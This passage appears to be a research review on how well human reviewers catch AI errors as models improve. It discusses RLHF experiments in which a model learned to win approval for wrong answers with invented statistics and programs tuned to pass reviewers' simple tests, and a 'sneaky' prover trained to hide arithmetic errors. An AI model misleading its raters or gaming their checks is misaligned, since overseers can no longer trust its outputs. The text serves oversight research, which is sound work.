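Scarecrow's main weakness here is that it counts only the problems workers noticed, so a factual error is counted only if the worker knew the claim was wrong. The count will fall if larger models make fewer factual errors, but also if they make errors that workers don't recognise. Dou and colleagues also found that GPT-3's results depended heavily on the settings for choosing each next word. Workers marked more errors in its text than in that of GPT-2 XL, a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters, when GPT-3 used the worst settings, and about as many as in the human text when it used the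 best. With the best settings, GPT-3 may have written as well as journalists, or the crowd workers may have missed errors that a fact-checker would have found.

Crowd workers were losing the cues they relied on. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. Each person saw human texts mixed with texts from either GPT-2 or GPT-3, and both models had received the same prompts. Accuracy was 57.9% among people who saw GPT-2 texts and 49.9%, about chance, among those who saw GPT-3 texts.

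The second group was about as confident as the first. In both, people chose "definitely" rather than "possibly" for around half of their answers. Clark and colleagues reviewed 150 explanations from people who had seen GPT-3 texts and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Focusing on form works well for weak models, which often make errors of that kind. Short training sessions before the task raised accuracy to 55% at most.

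This comparison of human judgement covers two generations, with the same kinds of text and random chance as a baseline. But it measures whether people recognise who wrote a text, not whether they find its errors. A recipe, for example, can pass as human because it has no errors. People who look for mistakes may also read more carefully than people who are guessing at an author.

Errors can also become harder to detect if they resemble the reviewer's own. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 logic problems for which a psychological theory predicts that people will make a particular mistake. According to the theory, people treat a problem as a question with several possible answers and tend to drop some of them too early. One problem is roughly that either Mary has an ace and another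 player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack, and that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while the statement about John is the true one. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people thought it did follow.

Richardson and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they prefer. Models solved about 41% of the problems on average, and those with higher scores did not solve more. But a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers were the mistakes that the theory predicts for people. The trend was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks. Since Arena scores come from human votes, models might score well because they reason like people. This explanation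 is less likely because the researchers found a similar trend when they used estimates of training compute and a set of standard benchmarks, though these comparisons covered fewer models.

A reviewer who would make the same mistake is likely to approve it, but no people judged the models' answers, so this is untested. People may also be more careful when checking someone else's conclusion than when drawing their own. The overall number of human-like fallacies did not clearly rise with model strength, so the finding concerns which errors stronger models make, not how many would get past a reviewer.

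According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also overstated the conclusions of scientific articles more than older models did. Spotting this error means comparing the summary with the article, which is the work a summary is supposed to save. The researchers suggest, as a possible reason rather than a result, that people who give feedback in training may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. If so, this would be optimisation against the rater.

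### What professional translators could still see

Machine translation improved earlier than chatbots did, and people have rated it for decades. Some years before chatbots became popular, researchers in the field therefore found that raters could no longer judge translations reliably.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the 2020 results of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. For each of two language pairs, it took ten sets of translations of the same news articles, including two or three by people. Crowd workers and professional translators rated every sentence or short segment from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked each error they found and how serious it was, with five points for a major error and one for most minor ones. The table gives the averages for some of the English-to-German translations.

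| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, best | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human, second | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human, free paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Machine, best | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Machine, weakest | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

On the same scale, crowd workers scored the second-best human translation 0.09 points above the best machine, and professionals scored it 0.95 points above. Crowd workers also preferred the best machine to the paraphrase, probably because they favour literal translations that are easy to rate. In Chinese to English, they gave a machine the highest score and ranked one of the two human translations seventh, whereas professionals ranked both human translations above every machine. The crowd averages are noisier because each segment had only one crowd rating and three professional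 ratings, but noise alone is unlikely to shrink the gap tenfold.

Most of the major errors the professionals marked were mistranslations, so they were not just stricter about style. In English to German, machine translations received about four times as many error points for mistranslation as human translations did. Crowd workers either missed these errors or did not mind them, and their ratings can't show which because they never had to mark errors. Freitag and colleagues cite an earlier study that found crowd workers more willing than professionals to accept subtle translation errors.

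This shows that detecting the errors of good translation systems takes more expertise than crowd workers have. It doesn't show whether the expertise needed has increased, because all the systems were from the same year. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a reason to think it has, since the studies that supported using crowd workers tested older, weaker systems, and their conclusions may not apply to better ones. If so, translation errors became harder to detect as the systems improved. But this conclusion rests on separate studies with different raters and methods, so it is weaker than if one group of raters had judged old and new systems together.

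The same paper argues that raters also need more context. Someone who sees isolated sentences cannot notice an error that appears only when sentences are compared, such as a name translated in two different ways. Raters may therefore have to read whole documents to find a strong system's errors, which takes longer.

### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies reports a detection rate for each of several model generations. To measure these rates, researchers would have to give the same tasks to old and new models, have the same reviewers judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare their verdicts with gold labels.

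Freitag and colleagues show why the same reviewers should judge each model generation. Their strictest professional rater gave 45% more error points than the most lenient in English-to-German translation, and 79% more in Chinese-to-English, even though all the raters had the same training and similar workloads. If one group of reviewers judged the old model and another the new one, a difference in strictness could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each rater judge all ten translations of a document, unlabelled and in random order.

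Reviewers who see several answers to the same question can find errors by comparing them, so to measure detection it would be better to rotate the answers. With four models and four groups of reviewers, each group could see a quarter of the questions answered by each model, so that every reviewer judges every question once and every model equally often. Removing the models' names may not be enough to hide which model wrote an answer, since newer models often format their answers differently. Editing the answers to look alike might remove part of what makes their errors convincing, so researchers could instead leave them as they are and ask reviewers at the end to guess which answers came from newer models.

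Mixing the answers also means that reviewers see errors at the same rate whichever model they are judging, so they have no reason to be less alert with the better one. In real use, they would be less alert with it. To measure this effect, a second set of reviewers could each judge only one model's answers, with errors at that model's normal rate. The difference between the two results would show how much of the fall in detection comes from reviewers being less alert.

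Gold labels are the hardest part to get right, because errors that the expert labellers miss drop out of the count. Suppose the new model makes 100 errors, the experts find 80, and reviewers catch 50 of those 80. The detection rate will appear to be 62.5% when it is really 50%. If the old model also makes 100 errors, and the experts find all of them and reviewers catch 60, its detection rate is 60%. The new model's errors would then appear slightly easier to detect than the old model's, although they are harder. Answer keys or thorough tests that reviewers cannot see would be safer than expert opinion, but they limit the study to tasks that have them.

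Studies should report reviewers' false alarms and the time they spend, because the detection rate can hold steady while both increase. Recruiting reviewers with different levels of skill, as Freitag and colleagues did, would also help. Including answers written by people would show whether the difficulty lies in the task or in the model. To separate subtler errors from the composition effect, researchers could compare detection on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, though these will tend to be the hardest.

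A study comparing how often people detect the errors of an old and a new model needs more questions when the new model makes fewer errors. Researchers need about 390 judged errors from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many takes about 1,000 questions if a model errs on 40% of them, but nearly 8,000 if it errs on 5%. Researchers could use fewer questions if several reviewers judged each error, but the result would then depend more on the particular errors chosen. They could also pick harder questions so that the new model errs more often, but the old model might then get nearly everything wrong, and many of its errors would be too obvious for a useful comparison.

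## Experiments that train a model and measure how often people are misled

Model generations differ in many ways at once, so comparing them would not show what made errors harder to find. An experiment can isolate one cause by training a single model and having people judge its answers before and after. Wen and colleagues did this with RLHF and found that people approved many more of the model's wrong answers after training. A later examination of their code revealed faults that limit what the result shows about ordinary RLHF.

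### Two small models and three rewards

Wen and colleagues used two open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. The researchers reduced each question's choices to the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for algorithmic puzzles from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the puzzle's unit tests.

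The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions. They trained a task-specific one on people's judgments, made without a time limit, of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one on almost 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that gave rewards without human ratings. In a pilot study, people who checked programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. The rule therefore gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest of its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 for another evaluator's verdict.

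The evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students for the reading questions, and engineering and computer science students for the programs. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, and kept 35 and 10 after a trial round, dropping those who were careless, cheated or agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

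### Approval rose and correctness did not

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong-approval rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
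| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The detection rate for wrong programs therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. On reading questions it fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward model, and from 53% to 30% with the general one. The reading task was already hard before the model was trained, when evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. After training with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than guessing.

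The table can also be used to check whether the evaluators had simply become more lenient. Every wrong verdict is either an approved error or a false alarm, meaning a correct output that was rejected. If correctness stays the same, the change in approved errors per 100 outputs is half the sum of the changes in wrong verdicts and approvals, and the change in false alarms is half the change in wrong verdicts minus the change in approvals. For programs, approved errors rose by about 14 per 100 and false alarms did not change. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, false alarms would have fallen. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and also rejected about 5 more correct ones, so they had become worse at recognizing both wrong and correct answers.

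Lack of effort doesn't explain the change either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part and the result just passed the usual 5% significance threshold.

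On reading questions, evaluators approved more of the wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF. When judging programs, they mostly reported 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were difficult.

### How the wrong answers got through

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the inventions more convincing after RLHF. In one example, about moving funds to open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can fool even someone who looks them up.

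Before RLHF, the model often made errors that evaluators noticed, such as defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, or badly confusing cause and effect. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its mistakes about causes were subtler.

Wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those written after RLHF could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one puzzle, the evaluators found the error in the program from before RLHF, which passed 58.3% of the full set of unit tests, but approved the one from after RLHF, which passed only 26.8%.

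The wrong programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more tangled branching, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic tested the programs instead. Testing was a weak check, because training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

Evaluators often looked first for code that might read past the end of a list, and the model made that mistake less often after RLHF. This is an improvement in itself, but it also removed one of the easiest ways to notice that a program was wrong.

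Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when the prompt contained a trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

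### What happened when the reward was correctness

If the flawed reward caused the problem, a perfect reward should largely prevent it. Wen and colleagues tested this by training with the answer key for reading questions and the full set of unit tests for programs, then asking evaluators to judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the wrong-approval rate increased much less than with the other rewards, as expected if the problem came from optimising against the rater.

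In the reading task, the answer key rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's arguments remained generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. "Unsure" counted as not approving, so part of the low wrong-approval rate reflects evaluators' doubt rather than their ability to detect errors. For programs, by contrast, evaluators' confidence came to predict better whether they were right.

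### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), they examined the released code and reran part of the experiment. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

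The cause appeared to be missing text. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated 86% to 89% of them insufficient. The reward model was not given the story. It scored each argument from only the question and the two possible answers, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the text.

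The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and its reward model could not penalise a wrong one. The obvious way to earn a higher score was to argue more persuasively. Wen and colleagues had found that correctness rose when the answer key supplied the reward, and they took this as a sign that their RLHF code worked. But that test could not have revealed that the reward model lacked the story, because it used the answer key in place of the reward model.

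Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can take in a whole story, and showed the full text to both it and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%.

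In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original pattern, which also depended on the older model or the prompts. They did not separate the effects of the model and the prompts, partly because each run needed eight data-centre processors for about three days.

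The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off the puzzle description in about a third of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its result.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

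In a reply published with Chandna and colleagues' critique, Wen and colleagues describe their work as a "model organism", a model that researchers give a flaw to study its consequences. They say that they meant the reward models to be flawed but did not intend the model to deceive people. By their account, they did not prompt it to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward it for deceiving anyone, and fooling a reward model is very different from fooling a person.

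They also defended the setup as realistic because popular training software often shortens inputs and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check an argument against a long text.

The argument about human raters is only partly convincing. Rushed raters may well skip the text, but the evaluators in this experiment had it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier studies the reply relies on, judges without the whole story had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. In the original paper, Wen and colleagues did not mention that the stories were cut or missing and called their method a "standard RLHF pipeline", so a reader could not have known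 that the reading model was mostly guessing.

### How much of the result survives

The evaluators did approve more wrong answers after this training, so the experiment shows that a model can become better at misleading people without being told to. But the reading results give little support to the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

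Still, models do get questions they can't answer, and some of their raters can't check the replies. If optimising against the rater does the most harm where the model can't find the right answer, the reading experiment is close to a pure case of that harm. Its results may apply to a chatbot asked about an obscure event, even if they give little evidence of how common such cases are in training.

The critique has an important gap because no people judged the answers in its new runs. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy and the reward model's score, but not the wrong-approval rate. After the repair, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and RLHF may have made those more convincing. If the wrong-approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, evaluators would have approved about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 20 after it. The number of approved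 wrong answers would have risen only if the rate had passed about 85%. So the repaired training could lead people to approve fewer wrong answers overall while making the remaining errors harder for them to detect.

The programming result is the stronger remaining evidence. Most of the puzzles were complete, and the model earned its reward by passing tests like those that human reviewers write. However, the experiment had only ten evaluators and used a hand-written rule in place of human ratings. The result also suggests that if a company trains a model on a few simple tests, reviewers who check its programs with similar tests will learn little, because the model has already been trained to pass them.

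*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of its responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These results support the broader concern, but the study didn't measure whether people looking for errors would miss more of them.

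### Training answers to be easier to check

Training can also make answers easier to check, but rewarding a model only for correct final answers had the opposite effect in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI study used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems, and it first trained a model with this reward alone. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Reviewers with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The decline was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

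No rater took part in that training, so optimisation against the rater can't explain the decline. The model received the same reward for a correct final answer whether or not the solution was readable. Replacing human ratings with an answer key removes the incentive to persuade people, but it doesn't ensure that people can check the result. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, so the extra mistakes could come from accepting wrong solutions, rejecting correct ones, or both. Someone who rejects a wrong solution because it is confusing has not been misled, but hasn't found the error either.

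To keep solutions readable, they set up a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In the version they studied most, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Each round of the game has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
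2. They train the prover, which a prompt assigns one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The sneaky role trains the verifier on deliberately hidden errors. The verifier should then reject wrong solutions even if they look good, and the helpful prover can only succeed by writing solutions that a weaker model can check. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

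The researchers randomly assigned solutions from different stages of training to 75 contractors and collected almost 16,000 verdicts, after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster after each successive stage. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems than before. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage, so a falling error rate can't have made them more or less alert.

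The sneaky prover, which had the opposite kind of training, wrote more convincing wrong solutions in later rounds. In an early round, it answered a problem about lemonade sales by speculating about whether the seller had a plan, which would not fool anyone. By the fourth round, it could write a clear solution to a problem about sharing the cost of paint with one arithmetic error in the middle: it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the solution had two people buying four gallons instead of three and each paying $100 instead of $75.

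In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, ten contractors judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds. They saw the earlier rounds first, so fatigue may have contributed to the fall in accuracy, or practice may have hidden part of it. The prompt also asked the sneaky prover for subtle flaws, so its errors are evidence of what a model can do when instructed, rather than of what ordinary training produces.

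The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, at about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the *legibility tax*. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) ran their experiment with Llama-2-7B. They trained a solver for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could check them, while keeping the solver's answers. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation barely lowered accuracy. A single model trained in a similar way to the original game got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee note that this model may have scored lower partly because it could not reason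 before writing its solution.

The translations were not tested on people. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which were about 43% of the total. Rewriting a wrong answer clearly might expose its error or make it more convincing, and only a study with human reviewers could show which. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, which could have either effect.

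### Training pressure and capability

Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF. RLHF changed how the model presented its answers without making it noticeably better at the tasks, so the experiment varied training pressure while capability stayed roughly fixed. It therefore does not by itself show that errors become subtler as capability rises, or that a larger model trained in the same way would mislead people more often.

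A more capable model might mislead people more often, because it could invent better evidence and anticipate more of the tests that reviewers write. But it would also find the right answer more often, and so have less reason to rely on persuasion. The repaired reading experiment illustrates the second possibility, although most of its accuracy gain came from giving the model the text rather than from using a better model.

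Kirchner and colleagues came closer to varying capability by changing the size of the verifier relative to the prover. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until the fifth round of training. One with a hundredth withstood every sneaky attack after the initial round, within the training time allowed. This suggests that a judge of fixed ability, such as a human rater, would become easier to fool as the prover grew. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the judges in these tests were models rather than people.

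A direct test would train models of several sizes with the same reward and have the same evaluators judge their answers before and after training. On questions that all the models got wrong, how often evaluators approved the answers before training would show whether larger models' errors are more convincing to begin with. The increase in that rate during training would show whether larger models also learn more from raters' mistakes.

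## Tests with known errors and what reviewers miss

Wen and colleagues knew whether each output was right or wrong, but mostly had to infer from examples why an evaluator had accepted a wrong one. Researchers can learn more if they know exactly what the error is, either because they planted it or because experts have confirmed it. They can then compare how often reviewers miss each kind of error.

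### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

In the experiments behind CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that a language model missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both models and the researchers.

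Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the programs and wrote critiques. To score the critiques, a contractor saw four of the same program side by side, with a description of the bug but no indication of who or what had written each one. The contractor then rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the bug.

The reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes per program but caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues plot the catch rates without giving the percentages. They report that contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time on bugs that an earlier rater had reported.

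One of their examples shows how a bug can survive a careful review. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which also lets through files in a different folder such as "/safedir-old". A reviewer who tries a few ordinary paths will see the function work every time. CriticGPT pointed out the bug, though it also overstated the severity of other issues in the same program.

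McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' misses, in order of importance:

1. They made fewer comments per program than the models did.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to spot.

Only the last reason is about how subtle the bugs were. A reviewer who wrote more or knew more might have caught many of the bugs missed for the other reasons. But the researchers ranked the reasons by reading the critiques and did not test the ranking in an experiment.

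A critique that lists many possible problems is more likely to include the real one, which complicates the comparison between humans and models. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from a lower threshold for reporting problems, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

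Contractors who worked with CriticGPT could edit its critiques. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. On bugs that earlier raters had reported, the edited critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false complaints, and if they seldom added comments, they probably caught few of the bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

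OpenAI has since trained code reviewers that can run programs and search a whole code repository. The company says this helps them find more real problems and raise fewer false ones. A later section discusses whether critics improve as fast as the models they check.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", to look for errors that raters had missed. Most of this data did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. This turned up hundreds of errors. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

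The gap between 6% and 24% does not mean that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding errors. CriticGPT selected the answers in the 24% group, and those answers were probably more likely to be wrong. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that did not exist, since OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes lead trainers to make labelling mistakes. No gold labels were available to check which answers were wrong.

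The 6% figure may understate the share of "flawless" answers with serious errors, because a second contractor will miss many of the errors that the first one missed. If second contractors catch 30% of the serious errors left in these answers and raise no false alarms, then 20% of the answers contain a serious error. The true share would be lower if some of the poor ratings were differences of opinion. Training rewarded the flawed answers as if nothing were wrong with them.

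### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. They had it attempt hard competition problems many times and collected pairs of programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell markedly as the problems got harder. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

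The researchers suspected that the critic failed because they had used much more computing power to find the solutions than to criticise them. The same contractors, with the same time limit, did worse on harder problems, as task shift predicts. However, the test included no human-written programs, so it can't show whether people's wrong programs would have been just as hard to recognise.

### What experts catch in five fields

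*FindTheFlaws* covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with some questions on law and surgery. Experts confirmed most of the flaws. For several of the datasets, the researchers also tested experts on the task they set the models, which was to judge whether a solution or sentence was flawed and say what was wrong with it. Another model checked whether the expert's description matched the gold annotation.

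| Material | Source of the flaws | Flawed items flagged | Correct items flagged | Flaw described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Programming puzzles | Bugs GPT-4 inserted on request | 98% | 1% | Not measured |
| Arguments about those programs | GPT-4's arguments for the wrong verdict | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | Models arguing for both answers | 82% | 4% | 59% |
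| Surgical arguments, by sentence | Models arguing for both answers | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Lojban arguments, by sentence | Models arguing for both answers | 87% | 1% | 87% |

The programming result is surprising because the researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 had missed when asked to check the code, yet people caught almost all of them. An error that is hard for a model to find is therefore not always hard for a person. The task may also have helped, because reviewers who called a program wrong had to supply a test case that it failed. This pushes reviewers to look for concrete evidence, which is a good way to find bugs in puzzles with clear rules.

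Medicine was much harder. Clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but they accepted more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-4 got about 80% of them wrong, and excluded any whose answer appeared on the first page of Google results. The clinicians also answered the questions themselves, with GPT-4's response in front of them, and matched the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Many of these errors may therefore have been hard to detect because the questions were hard, regardless of who answered them.

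The answer key adds some uncertainty, because it came from an American exam and most of the clinicians had trained or practised in Britain. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians who answered each one agreed with the key. If the key was right on those questions, excluding them makes the clinicians look more accurate than they were.

Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was known to get only 20% of such questions right. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who had split the questions among themselves, did not change on either measure. The warning may have made one doctor more sceptical, but the questions before and after it were different, so this was not a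 controlled test.

Experts also had trouble with explanations that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. When GPT-4 correctly said whether a program worked but gave a bad explanation, the experts' descriptions of the flaw matched the gold annotation only 26% of the time. This may be partly because two experts can describe different real flaws in the same explanation. But in the common failures the researchers examined, experts and models alike often missed subtle errors in such explanations. A reader who already knows that the conclusion is right has less reason to check the reasoning.

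Some errors probably escaped the expert labellers too. On the surgical arguments, two doctors independently checked each of 2,383 sentences. Both found a problem in 598 sentences, and only one did in another 479. If every marked sentence was flawed and each doctor independently had the same chance of catching any given error, that chance was about 71%, and the two together missed about 96 more errors. The researchers excluded sentences on which the doctors disagreed from their tests, so the 90% detection rate in the table applies only to errors that two reviewers had agreed on. The rate for all errors is probably lower.

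### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared different kinds of error more directly. They showed a model 400 social situations, each as a picture with a short description, and had it explain step by step whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They checked that the explanations were sound and then edited most of them, either removing a step that the conclusion depended on, making the explanation contradict itself, or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the description. Each of 800 online workers saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

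| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Some of these readers will have said "yes" without noticing the planted error, as 15.5% did when there was none. If readers who overlook a planted error still report one 15.5% of the time, then only about 28% noticed a missing step, compared with 63% for a contradiction and 60% for an invented detail.

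Readers also reported errors more often when the final verdict was wrong, meaning that it disagreed with the benchmark's label for the situation. Even for unedited explanations, the share reporting an error rose from 4% to 27%, so many readers seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as proof of bad reasoning. When the same correction is applied separately to right and wrong verdicts, the share who noticed a contradiction rises from 53% with a right verdict to 75% with a wrong one. The share rises from 49% to 70% for invented details but hardly changes for missing steps, from 28% to 29%. A suspicious verdict may prompt readers to look harder at what the explanation contains, but that does not help them see what it leaves out. These estimates rest on only about 100 readers per condition.

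Missing steps were also the most common error in unedited explanations written by six models. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought some missing steps too obvious to state, and skipping an obvious step does little harm to an explanation. Online workers also have no checklist for a moral argument, unlike the physicians described earlier, who caught omissions in messages to patients about as often as other errors. Expertise may therefore help most with omissions, though neither study tested this.

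Wording also affected how often readers reported an error. They did so in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These averages include the unedited explanations, so part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. Confident wording had the largest effect on the detection of missing steps. It did not increase readers' agreement with the verdict or their stated trust in the model, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the problem.

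*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) reported something similar with an early version of ChatGPT. Programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers contained misinformation. This means that in about 27% of comparisons, a programmer chose an answer that was at least partly wrong. In interviews, participants said the answers' polite language, textbook style and thoroughness had convinced them. A programmer can notice a mistake and still find the answer more useful, so the 77% is not a wrong-approval rate.

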